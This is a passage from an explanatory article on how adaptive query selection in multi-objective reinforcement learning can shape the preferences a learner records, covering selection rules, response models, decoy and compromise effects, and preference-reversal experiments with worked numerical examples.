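# How adaptive query selection shapes the preferences a learner records

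## Asking people to choose between policies

Adaptive preference elicitation is a method of finding out what someone wants by asking a series of questions, each chosen based on the answers so far. Market researchers use it, as do people who build recommender systems and artificial agents that act on a person's behalf. The method is usually based on the assumption that the person already has a preference, which the questions reveal. Since about 1970, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often work out what they prefer while answering, and that the options they are shown affect the result. When that happens, the choice of questions partly determines the preference that the system records.

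The problem has a clear mathematical form in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. In the standard version, reward is a single number. But Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that most practical problems have more than one objective. The operator of a dam, for example, wants electricity, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, and improving one often worsens another.

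### Policies, objectives and weights

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each step gives a separate reward for each objective. A policy's value is the list of expected total rewards, one per objective, usually with later rewards counting for less. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Some pairs of policies can't be ranked this way, because each policy is better on a different objective. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and moving along it means giving up some of one objective to gain on another.

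As a running example, suppose a self-driving car can follow one of four policies, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and on safety. A user who puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety has utility u = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | u at w = 0.3 | u at w = 0.5 | u at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 6 | 5.2 |
| Fast | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 6 | 6.8 |
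| Extreme | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Decoy | 7 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 | 5.8 |

Careful, Fast and Extreme are on the Pareto front. The decoy is not, because Fast is both quicker and safer than the decoy. Careful is slower than the decoy and so does not dominate it. The difference u(Fast) − u(Careful) is 8w − 4, so the user prefers Fast if w is above 0.5 and Careful if it is below.

The three policies on the front tie at a weight of exactly 0.5. Extreme scores highest at any larger weight and Careful at any smaller one, so Fast is never the sole best policy. No weighted sum can therefore represent the utility of someone who strictly prefers Fast to the other two.

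Hayes and colleagues recommend computing the policies that could be best for some user and letting the user choose among them. An engineer more or less fixes w instead when he combines all the objectives into one reward, trains the agent, looks at its behaviour and adjusts the reward. Hayes and colleagues object that he sees only the mixtures he happens to try, and that doubling the reward for power output need not double the power. They also think that a government, say, should decide how much flood risk to accept for the sake of irrigation, rather than whoever writes the reward function.

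Asking the user directly for the weights w does not work well either. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who would have to state a weight of 3 for scenery, 2 for traffic and 1 for road surface. Few people can do that, but most can say which of two routes they would rather take, so the learner (the system that asks the questions and estimates the preference) has to infer the weights from choices.

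### The query loop

The inference runs in a loop.

1. The learner starts from an estimate, typically a probability for each possible weight or each possible utility function.
2. It picks a query, meaning two or more policies for the user to compare. Rules for this differ, though many favour policies whose order is still in doubt.
3. The user sees the policies, as scores, as a chart or as sample runs.
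4. The user names a favourite and the learner stores the answer.
5. The learner raises the probability of the weights that made this answer likely, lowers the rest, and goes back to the second step.

When the questions stop, the learner records its current estimate as the user's preference. That estimate may not match what the user wanted before the session or what she wants a week later.

Interactive Thompson sampling is one loop of this kind. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) describe and extend it in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*. They study bandits, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the payoff. In their extended version, the learner draws two random guesses from its current estimates, each covering both the options' payoffs and the user's utility function.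 If the guesses agree on the best option, the learner does not ask the user anything. If they disagree, the two options become a candidate query, which the learner skips if one option dominates the other, because the answer is already known. The learner asks fewer questions as its estimates become more certain.

The original algorithm assumed that users judge options by a weighted sum of the objectives, and Roijers and colleagues tested it on a simulated user who did not. This user multiplied the two objectives together, which made a balanced option at (0.4, 0.4) the best of five. No weighted sum can rank that option above both (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The original algorithm's losses kept growing, while those of the extended version levelled off.

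Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, study how to help a user choose from an existing front. They compared several query formats, including pairwise comparison and ranking. In the pairwise format, the winner of each comparison is compared with a new policy in the next. In ranking, the user starts with two policies and adds one to the list each round, and can still reorder the earlier ones. Ranking produced better estimates, and participants in the user study liked it best. In both formats each question builds on the earlier ones, and in ranking the user also sees a growing set of options. The comparison of estimates relied on simulated users, who follow a given utility function, so those runs could not have shown whether a format alters the preference itself. Zintgraf and colleagues did restrict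 queries to achievable policies, partly because others "could bias the user".

Shao and colleagues proved that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy with a number of comparisons that grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives. In their model, the user names the better policy whenever the utilities differ by more than a small amount ε, and otherwise replies that she cannot tell them apart. They also propose showing each policy as a few sample runs with their probabilities. For example, a user might choose between a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise, and a subway ride that always takes an hour.

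### How the learner interprets an answer

Every loop needs a response model, an assumption about how a preference turns into an answer. A very common one is the logistic model, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

The number β measures how reliably the user picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she hardly ever errs. When she chooses between Fast and Careful with β = 1, a user at w = 0.5 picks Fast half the time, a user at 0.6 picks it 69% of the time, and a user at 0.75 picks it 88% of the time. The model is still in use. For example, *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) trains a reward model with it and applies its method to highway driving.

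The same formula can be used to update the learner's estimate after each answer. Suppose the learner starts with three equally likely weights on speed, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the user chooses Fast. The formula gives that answer a probability of about 17%, 50% and 83% under the three weights. Bayes' rule rescales these figures to sum to 100%, so the weights now have probabilities of about 11%, 33% and 55%. This one answer raises the average weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.59.

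One assumption behind this step is that the utility stays fixed, so u(Fast) is the same number in the first question as in the twentieth, whatever else the user has seen. Roijers and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's utility function does not depend on the options available. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the user has true utility values and consults them indirectly, with some random error. (Both papers use bell-shaped errors instead of the logistic curve, which changes the numbers very little.) Such errors don't favor either option, so they average out over enough questions.

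The other assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. When a query shows more than two policies, the logistic model makes the probability of choosing each one proportional to exp(βu). The odds of choosing Fast over Careful are then exp(β(8w − 4)), whatever other policies the query shows. Adding a third policy can reduce the shares of both, but only by the same proportion.

### When other options change the answer

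A context effect is a change in the choice between two options caused by what else is shown. Psychologists have described several, and each can occur in the car example. In that example, a user with w = 0.5 and β = 1 chooses Careful and Fast equally often.

When the decoy at (7, 3) is added, the model predicts that Careful and Fast each fall to about 42% of choices, with 16% for the decoy. In the **decoy effect**, also called the attraction effect, people instead choose Fast more often than they did without the decoy. The decoy makes Fast look good because it is clearly worse than Fast but not clearly worse than Careful.

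When Extreme replaces the decoy, all three policies have a utility of 6, so the model predicts that people will choose each one a third of the time. The **compromise effect** is a rise in choices of Fast because it is now the middle option, between Careful and Extreme.

The **similarity effect** is the tendency of a new option to draw more choices from the option it resembles than from the others. If a near-copy of Fast is added at (8.2, 3.8), people who lean toward speed split between the two fast policies, while Careful keeps most of its half. The logistic model again predicts that each policy gets a third of the choices. The effect can arise even when everyone's preferences are settled, if some people want speed and others want safety. Extreme is also more like Fast than like Careful, so the compromise and similarity effects work in opposite directions when Extreme is added, and only an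 experiment can show which is stronger.

An **order effect** is a change in an answer caused by earlier questions or options. A user who has just compared Fast with the decoy may judge Fast more favorably when next comparing it with Careful. Order effects matter to a query loop even if every screen shows a single pair, because the user still remembers a third option from a recent pair.

A learner that shows only policies on the Pareto front will not put the decoy next to Fast. This gives some protection, but only if the learner has identified the front, and a system that is still training its policies may not have done so. The filter does not remove Extreme or the near-twin, because both are on the front. All of these effects can most easily change the user's choice when w is close to 0.5 and she is nearly indifferent.

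### Where the idea of constructed preference came from

The doubt about fixed utilities predates these algorithms and came from experiments with gambles. Theories of rational choice assume that two equivalent ways of asking about preferences should produce the same ordering, which Slovic calls procedure invariance in his 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*. For example, if a person would rather play one of two bets, she should also set a higher minimum selling price for that bet.

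Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for cases where people's choices between bets conflict with the prices they put on them. They paired bets with nearly equal expected value. The P bet in each pair offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The $ bet offered a smaller chance of a larger win, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, in which no money was at stake, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named a minimum selling price for each.

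The students chose the P bet about half the time. For every pair in which they had chosen the P bet, 127 of them (73%) later put a higher price on the $ bet. Students rarely did the opposite, choosing the $ bet and then pricing the P bet higher. These students rated their preferences as strongly when they went on to reverse them as when they did not, so they had not been wavering.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to eliminate the effect. In their third experiment, they tested 14 students individually and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. They asked for each choice and each price three times, reminding the students of their earlier answers before the last one. Six students still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. Their second experiment, which asked for buying prices, weakened the effect, apparently because people named less inflated prices for the $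 bets.

They asked whether a single true ordering plus random mistakes, the structure that the response models above share, could account for the data. The best-fitting version of such a model makes the two kinds of mismatch equally common. In the first experiment, however, the predicted kind made up 42.5% of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1%; in the third, the figures were 32.1% and 4.8%. Because the errors fall mostly in one direction, averaging over more answers in the query loop does not remove them.

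Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people process the information differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward for the odds, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives the probabilities more attention. One student said his assessment of the $ bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something", which anyone designing a comparison query might keep in mind. The experimenters showed students how a trader could exploit their answers by selling them the $ bet at their high price, swapping it for the P bet, and buying that back at their low price. Most then revised some of their answers, but two refused.

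The finding held up in later experiments. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas. For a typical pair, 87% of those who chose the P bet asked more for the $ bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen ways the result might be an artefact and ran a study in 1979 to discredit it, but they still found the reversals. Slovic also reports that the reversals disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few query loops have any of these features.

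Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the reversals mainly to pricing in a 1990 experiment. Circular choices accounted for 10% of the reversals, and a mismatch between choosing and pricing accounted for the other 90%, most often because people priced the $ bet too high. Slovic warns against concluding that choices show the true preference and prices distort it. He concludes from this and similar results that preferences are often "constructed—not merely revealed" when someone asks for them. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had argued similarly in a 1992 review that people seldom hold a finished ranking in memory, and instead build one with whatever shortcuts suit the task.

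Preference reversals removed the presumption that a fixed utility lies behind every answer, so how far choices depend on the other options shown became an open question for experiments. The reversals do not by themselves show that a learner that asks only for choices is flawed. Its designers can reply that they avoid prices and ratings because of such reversals, and Zintgraf and colleagues argue that comparisons are easier for people and more stable over time.

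### Three ways a record can go wrong

If the weight on speed recorded at the end of a session does not match what the user wanted at the start, the mismatch could have three quite different explanations.

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion from sound answers even when the user's preferences stay the same. Imagine a user who multiplies speed by safety, so that Careful and Fast are worth 32 each and Extreme is worth 20. If she is asked to choose between Fast and Extreme, she picks Fast, and a learner that assumes a weighted sum infers that w is below 0.5. If she is asked to choose between Careful and a very slow policy at (2, 10), she picks Careful, and the same learner infers that w is above 0.5. Her recorded weight therefore depends on which end of the front the questions came from. Shao and colleagues describe another way the estimate can go wrong. If two policies differ so little on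 one objective that the user cannot tell them apart, a learner that treats them as equal may give that objective a weight of zero, however much she cares about it. They choose their comparison policies to avoid this.

In a **momentary shift**, the user's answer changes only while the decoy is on the screen. A user at w = 0.48 leans slightly toward Careful, but she picks Fast when the decoy is shown and would pick Careful again if it were removed. The learner's response model has no term for the decoy, so the learner uses her answer as evidence about w. A single answer of this kind can move the estimate from 0.5 to 0.59, as in the update above, and the next question is then based on the wrong estimate.

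The session may change the user's preference lastingly. Suppose she arrives at w = 0.4, spends the session looking at fast policies and defending her choices to herself, and leaves at w = 0.6. Hayes and colleagues count changes of mind among the reasons for keeping many policies, since a user can then switch without retraining the agent, but they treat such changes as coming from outside the system. The questions could also cause them. A recorded weight of 0.6 would then describe the user correctly from that day on. Whether to call the recorded weight a mistake depends on whether her earlier leaning was a real preference or only a starting point, and there is no agreement on that.

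A momentary shift, a lasting change and a skewed estimate need different remedies, so it helps to tell them apart. Asking the same question some days later, without the decoy, separates the first two, because the user's old answer returns only if the shift was momentary. This test doesn't detect a skewed estimate, since the user gives the same answer both times. To detect one, the learner has to ask about policies from another part of the front and check whether the recorded weight predicts her answers.

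## Why informative questions are easily tipped

A learner that picks its own questions must first score the candidates, and scoring rules serve different aims. *Action*, a chapter of a Stanford course on learning from preferences, distinguishes measuring what the user wants as exactly as possible from choosing well for her despite the remaining uncertainty. Rules for measurement favour the question whose answer would reveal most about the weight w, while rules for choosing well favour the one whose answer would most improve the policy the learner recommends. Both kinds tend eventually to select questions on which the user is torn and therefore easy to sway. How much this distorts the recorded weight depends less on the tie itself than one might expect.

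### Rules that measure the weight

Let x be the rate at which the utility difference between two policies changes with w. For Fast and Careful, the difference is 8w − 4, so x = 8. Two moderate policies at (6.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 6.5) also tie at w = 0.5, but their difference is 2w − 1, so x = 2.

Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely one observation pins down an unknown number. For a single answer under the logistic model it is

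I(w) = (βx)² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the user picks the first policy. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to 0.045 when p is 95.3%. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of slides from the same course, accordingly recommends asking where p is close to one half, and puts the possible saving in annotation cost at 80%. The x² term matters just as much. With β = 1, a user at w = 0.5 is exactly tied on both pairs above, yet an answer about Fast and Careful carries 16 units of information and an answer about the moderate pair carries 1.

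With several objectives, w and x become lists of numbers. When β is 1, one common rule, D-optimal design, picks the pair with the largest log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx). Here Σ describes the learner's uncertainty about each weight and how those uncertainties are related. The rule favours pairs that differ along the directions in which the weights are most uncertain.

Computing p requires a value for w, which the learner does not have. Information gain avoids this by averaging over every weight that the learner still considers possible:

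gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of a two-way answer, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the user's answer. The second measures how unpredictable her answer would still be if the learner knew w. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to robots. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with a logistic response model to choose questions about investment portfolios.

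Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain as a replacement for volume removal, a rule that Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had analysed in 2017. An answer lowers the probability of the weights that made it unlikely, and the volume removed is the total reduction before the learner rescales the probabilities. For a pair of policies, the expected volume removed is 2 × (average p) × (1 − average p). The rule is flawed because only the average counts. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options therefore gets the highest possible score.

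The table scores three questions for a learner that gives equal probability to weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with β = 1.

| Question | Fisher information at w = 0.5 | Information gain (bits) | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or Careful | 16 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| (6.5, 5.5) or (5.5, 6.5) | 1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Fast or an identical copy | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question, which is useless, usually gets stuck on a more useful one first.

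Market researchers use a related geometric method, called the polyhedral method. The learner keeps the set of all weights consistent with the answers so far and looks for a question that cuts the set roughly in half. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, list the criteria behind the standard version, including nondominance (neither option beats the other on everything) and choice balance (the two options have about equal appeal). In their own version, the learner first decides where to cut and then constructs a pair that produces the cut. They assume that the user never makes an error, which makes Fast against Careful and the moderate pair interchangeable, because both cut at w = 0.5.

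### Rules that look for the best policy

At any point in a session the learner has a policy it would recommend, the one with the highest expected utility. The expected value of information is the amount by which an answer should improve on that:

V = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now

When weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are equally likely, Careful, Fast and Extreme each have an expected utility of 6. Suppose the learner asks the user to choose between Careful and Extreme. An error-free answer shows which one the user prefers and raises the expected utility of the learner's recommendation to 6.8, so the question is worth 0.8.

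V is slow to compute because the learner has to find the best recommendation again for every possible answer to every candidate question. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, replace it with the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

EUBO(A, B) = E[max{u(A), u(B)}]

They prove that, if the user makes no errors, any pair that maximises EUBO also maximises V, though a pair that maximises V may not maximise EUBO. For example, asking about Fast and Careful separates the weights as well as asking about Extreme and Careful, so V is 0.8 for both. EUBO ranks Extreme and Careful higher, at 6.8 against 6.53, because the learner would go on to recommend those policies. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) extend the rule to sets of any size in *qEUBO* and bound the loss when answers contain logistic errors.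 The chosen question falls short of the best error-free question by at most 0.28/β for pairs and about 0.60/β for sets of four. They credit Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier with an analogous result from 2010, which linked the best set of options to ask about with the best set to recommend.

Lin and colleagues compared EUBO with an information-gain rule in simulations. EUBO did at least as well on every problem, and information gain did nearly as well when it searched the same range of achievable outcomes. The simulated users picked the worse option 10% of the time, no matter how close the two options were. A second error model, in which mistakes are more likely when the options are nearly tied, gave similar results. Neither model includes errors that consistently favor one direction.

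In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) also value a question by the recommendation it leads to, but they plan for the worst case instead of the average. In their example, a Los Angeles agency must choose a policy for allocating scarce housing to homeless people. The candidate policies differ in fairness, efficiency and interpretability, and such a survey has room for about ten questions. The best questions depend on whether the aim is to maximize worst-case utility or minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the utility lost by not choosing the best policy.

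### The factor that the formulas share

Suppose the display favours one option, for instance by putting a decoy beside it, and model the effect as a small bonus δ added to that option's utility. The papers behind the selection rules do not study such a bonus, so the results below are derived from their formulas and the logistic model.

The bonus changes the probability of choosing the favoured option by about

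βp(1 − p)δ

The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the Fisher information. Both formulas contain it because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so a small change in utility there has the largest effect on the answer, whether the change comes from the user's real weight or from the display. With β = 1 and δ = 0.4, the probability rises from 50% to 60% for a tied pair, but only from 95.3% to 96.8% for a lopsided pair with a utility difference of 3.

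The learner records a weight rather than the probability of an answer, and a shift of 1.5 percentage points in that probability at the top of the curve can change the weight as much as a shift of 10 points in the middle. The larger shifts in probability near a tie are therefore not enough reason for a learner to avoid ties.

### How far the recorded weight moves

A learner may ask the same question many times and settle on the weight that best predicts the answers. The bonus raises the share of answers for the favoured policy by about βp(1 − p)δ, and an error of e in the weight raises the predicted share by about βp(1 − p)xe. The prediction matches the answers when these two increases are equal. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so this happens at e = δ/x.

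When the questions differ, a maximum-likelihood fit gives approximately

e ≈ Σ p(1 − p)xδ / Σ p(1 − p)x²

where x is positive if a higher w favours the first policy, and δ is positive if the display does. If δ and x are the same for every question, e is again δ/x, and tied and lopsided pairs bias the estimate equally. A user at w = 0.5 is tied between Fast and Careful, and a bonus of 0.4 for Fast makes her look like a user at 0.55. A user at w = 0.875 prefers Fast by 3 points, and the same bonus makes her look like a user at 0.925. Both errors are 0.05.

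A tie matters if the bonus δ is larger there. In an example with twenty questions, all with x = 8, the user is tied on ten and leans by 3 points on the other ten. If the display sways her only on the tied questions, the error is 0.042, which is 85% of what it would be if the display swayed her on all twenty. If it sways her only on the other ten, the error is 0.008. The tied questions contribute more to the error because the learner gets more information from them. Experiments would have to determine whether people are easier to sway near a tie, meaning that δ is larger there.

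The error in w also depends on the size of x. With δ = 0.4, comparing Fast with Careful gives an error of 0.05, while the moderate pair, with x = 2, gives an error of 0.20. This assumes the same bonus for both pairs. A display may have less room to favor one of two similar policies, and if δ shrinks in proportion to x, the errors are equal. Within one session, the wide pairs also reduce the effect of the close ones, because each answer counts in proportion to x². Asking the two tied questions equally often gives an error of 0.059, close to the wide pair's 0.05.

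Whether errors add up depends on the direction of the bonus. If users favour whatever appears on the left, the learner can swap sides at random and the errors will mostly cancel. Swapping doesn't help if the bonus always goes to the faster policy, because that policy gets the bonus on either side.

In a short session, ordinary noise can hide this bias. After n answers on tied pairs, the standard error of the weight is 2/(βx√n), so the bias δ/x amounts to βδ√n/2 standard errors, whatever the value of x. With β = 1 and δ = 0.4, the bias is 0.6 standard errors after ten answers, one after 25 and two after 100. Because the response model doesn't account for answers that lean one way, the learner becomes more confident in the wrong weight with each answer.

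More answers do not help if the bonus exceeds the gap between the options. A user who prefers Careful by 0.2 points picks Fast 45% of the time, but a bonus of 0.4 for Fast raises this to 55%, so the worse policy wins most of the repeated comparisons. Astudillo and colleagues prove that a learner using their rule on pairs ends up recommending the best option, but their conditions exclude this case. They require either that users pick the better option with a fixed probability above one half, however close the two are, or that users' utilities for different options always differ by some minimum amount.

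Methods that assume perfect answers do no better. With the bonus in place, the user answers as if her weight were w + δ/x, so a learner that keeps halving the possible range converges on that value. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* that one wrong answer can make such a method discard the true weight for good. In their alternative, the learner keeps any weight that contradicts at most a few more answers than the best-fitting one. This protects it from occasional errors, which they model as independent and equally likely on every question. But errors that all favour speed would keep counting against the true weight.

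### When the learner is unsure but the user is not

The Stanford slides advise asking questions where p is near one half. For information gain, they also advise asking when the model is uncertain but the human can answer clearly. These two pieces of advice conflict only if the learner and the user are unsure about the same questions, and early in a session they may be unsure about different ones.

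An informative question can be hard to tip. Suppose the learner knows only that w is either 0.1 or 0.9. It cannot predict whether the user will choose Fast or Careful, so the average p is one half, but at either weight the user picks the policy that suits her 96% of the time. The question yields 0.76 bits, over three times as much as in the earlier table, yet a bonus of 0.4 for the policy she already prefers raises her probability of choosing it by only 1.3 percentage points.

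This changes as the estimate becomes more precise. Once the learner has narrowed w to a small range with variance s², information gain is approximately ½(βx)²p(1 − p)s², measured with natural logarithms, which is the Fisher information multiplied by s²/2, a factor that is the same for every question. By then the learner can predict the user's answers about as well as anyone could, so it is uncertain only when she is torn between the options.

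The experiments by Bıyık and colleagues fit this pattern, at least for the early part of a session. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that could reach for a plate at any speed up to 10 metres per second. A learner that only tries to halve the range would ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which she cannot tell apart. In simulations, questions chosen by information gain led to fewer wrong answers than those chosen by volume removal, especially among the early questions.

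They then asked 15 people about a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 people about a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The study measured how easy the questions were, but it didn't test whether anything in the display could sway an answer. Participants also began by ranking the features that mattered to them, which may have settled their preferences before the questions started. And 15 questions are few for observing what happens once the robot's estimate of a person's preferences is precise.

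### Wide pairs and close pairs

The rules also differ in which tied pairs they select. An information rule scores pairs higher when x is larger, so among tied pairs it selects the one whose policies are furthest apart on the objectives. In the car example, that pair is Careful and Extreme, with x = 12. EUBO selected the same pair above because Careful, Fast and Extreme lie on a straight line and the best policy is nearly always at one end.

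The rules can select different questions when the front is curved. If there is a policy at every point where speed² + safety² = 100, each weight has its own best policy, which for w = 0.5 is about (7.1, 7.1). When the learner has narrowed w to two equally likely values, the pair with the highest EUBO consists of the best policy for each value. The table shows how that pair changes as the values move closer together. The last column gives the error for a learner that relies only on such questions, with δ = 0.4.

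| Weights still possible | Pair with the highest EUBO | x | Error in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.8 | (9.7, 2.4) or (2.4, 9.7) | 14.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | (8.3, 5.5) or (5.5, 8.3) | 5.5 | 0.07 |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | (7.3, 6.8) or (6.8, 7.3) | 1.1 | 0.35 |

An information rule would choose the question about (10, 0) and (0, 10) in all three cases. With x = 20, the same bonus makes the learner's estimate of w wrong by 0.02.

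Astudillo and colleagues show a similar drift in a one-dimensional example. After ten comparisons, five of them random, their rule had found a good option and was comparing it with alternatives. They regard this as a strength, because a rival rule that avoids options whose value is already known can stall without determining whether anything else is better. But the user sees the current favourite repeatedly, which makes order effects more likely to matter.

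The 0.35 in the table is usually less serious than it looks. For a user at w = 0.5, a session with five questions of each kind ends with an error of about 0.035, because the early, wide comparisons largely determine the estimate. Choosing the wrong policy from the closest pair also lowers utility by only about 0.02 points for a user at w = 0.52. If the learner only has to recommend a policy from this front, tipping the user at that stage does almost no harm.

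The harm comes when someone reuses the weight. Suppose a housing agency answers close questions about this year's candidate policies, and an analyst applies the recorded weight to a different set next year. The new policies may lie much further apart, and a weight that was good enough for the first choice could lead the agency to choose the wrong policy. The error would be larger if the analyst had fitted the weight only to the last few answers.

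### Questions that show three or more policies

Larger sets of options can speed up learning. In simulations by Astudillo and colleagues, showing four options instead of two reduced the number of questions needed to reach a given result. Going from four to six helped less, and less consistently. An earlier study by Siivola and colleagues had found little benefit from going beyond two. Astudillo and colleagues' simulated users followed the logistic model, so the results don't show whether context effects would reduce the gains.

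Restricting questions to the Pareto front keeps out the decoy at (7, 3) but does not prevent compromises. With two objectives, the order of policies on the front from slowest to fastest is also the order from safest to least safe, so if a learner shows three different policies from the front, the middle one is always a compromise. With three objectives, the learner can sometimes avoid this, for example by showing policies that each excel at a different objective.

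On the curved front, a learner that considers weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely and follows the EUBO rule would show the best policy for each. The middle policy is the best one for w = 0.5, the learner's current average. A user whose weight is really 0.7 should pick the middle policy 34% of the time and the fast one 59%. A bonus of 0.4 for being in the middle changes these figures to 44% and 50%. So if people favour compromises, their answers will tend to confirm what the learner already believes. This is a prediction from the formulas that an experiment could test.

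EUBO partly protects against the similarity effect, because adding an exact copy of an option doesn't raise the expected utility of the best option. But late in a session, all the policies worth asking about are similar, so near-copies are hard to avoid.

Escamocher and colleagues drop every option that is not the best under any set of weights, which is a stricter filter than keeping everything on the front. In the car example, this removes the decoy. It would also remove a policy at (6, 5.9), which is on the front, because either Careful or Extreme scores higher at every weight. Removing this compromise would be a mistake for a user who multiplies speed by safety, since she would prefer it to any of the original four policies.

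All of this assumes that the learner has the true scores, but a reinforcement-learning system usually estimates them from a limited number of runs. If each score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of half a point, there is a 15% chance that the decoy will appear to beat Fast on at least one objective, in which case Fast no longer rules it out. With a standard deviation of one point, the chance is 42%. If the learner then shows the user its estimated scores, the decoy looks like a legitimate alternative with some advantage. If it shows recordings of the policies in action instead, the user may notice that the decoy is both slower and less safe than Fast, which the learner's estimates missed.

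Near-decoys can appear even when the estimates are perfect. A policy at (7, 4.1) belongs on the front because it is slightly safer than Fast, but many users would ignore a tenth of a point and see only that it is slower. A remembered option can also act as a decoy. In the method of Lin and colleagues, the learner draws a new guess at the achievable outcomes before each question, so an option in one question can be worse in every respect than an option in the previous question. Checking for dominance within each pair would not catch this.

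## Experiments on decoys and compromises among nearly tied options

Experiments are needed to measure how large a bonus δ a display can give an option and whether that bonus grows near a tie. Psychologists have measured decoy effects since 1982, using consumer goods, gambles and simple shapes, nearly always with two main options of about equal value. No published experiment seems to have presented decoys or compromises to live users choosing between reinforcement-learning policies, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of choice.

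### The founding experiments

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto published the first decoy experiment in 1982, and *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. In each of several product categories (including cars, restaurants and beers), 93 people chose between two options that traded one feature against another, such as price against quality. Two weeks later they faced the same choices with a decoy added. The share choosing the option that beat the decoy, called the target, rose by nine percentage points on average, which is impossible under the logistic model.

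In a follow-up the next year, Huber and Puto found that a decoy can work even if it is not worse than the target on every attribute, as long as it is clearly inferior overall. The near-decoy at (7, 4.1) could therefore sway users even though it is on the Pareto front.

Douglas Wedell repeated the test in 1991 with gambles worth about $10 on average. In one problem, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which has both a lower chance and a smaller prize than the first gamble only, or a 62% chance of $13, which has both a lower chance and a smaller prize than the second only. In about 20% of cases, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time picking the one that beat it on both counts. A decoy that favoured neither gamble had no such effect, so adding a third option is not enough by itself to cause the switch.

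Itamar Simonson studied compromises alongside decoys in 1989. In the best-known example, from his 1992 work with Amos Tversky, people chose between cameras whose quality rose with their price. They chose a mid-priced camera over a cheap one more often when the set also included an expensive one. Simonson and Tversky called this extremeness aversion. An option at either end of a set has a large disadvantage on some attribute, while the middle option has only moderate ones.

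### Widening the gap between the options

If two options are equally good, a person loses nothing when a decoy makes her switch between them. The economist Alvin Roth therefore asked in 1996 for a graph of preference reversals against the difference in expected value between the options. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) tested this relationship for decoys in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*.

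They first tested 47 people on pairs of gambles with expected values of 8, 11, 14 or 17, so the gap within a pair was 0, 3, 6 or 9. Coloured squares showed the probabilities and amounts, and people had five seconds to view each choice. Each gamble in a pair served as the target half the time. The reversal rate was the target's share of choices minus the competitor's share, so a person unaffected by the decoys would score zero. The rate was clearly positive at gaps of 0 and 3, and indistinguishable from zero at 6 and 9.

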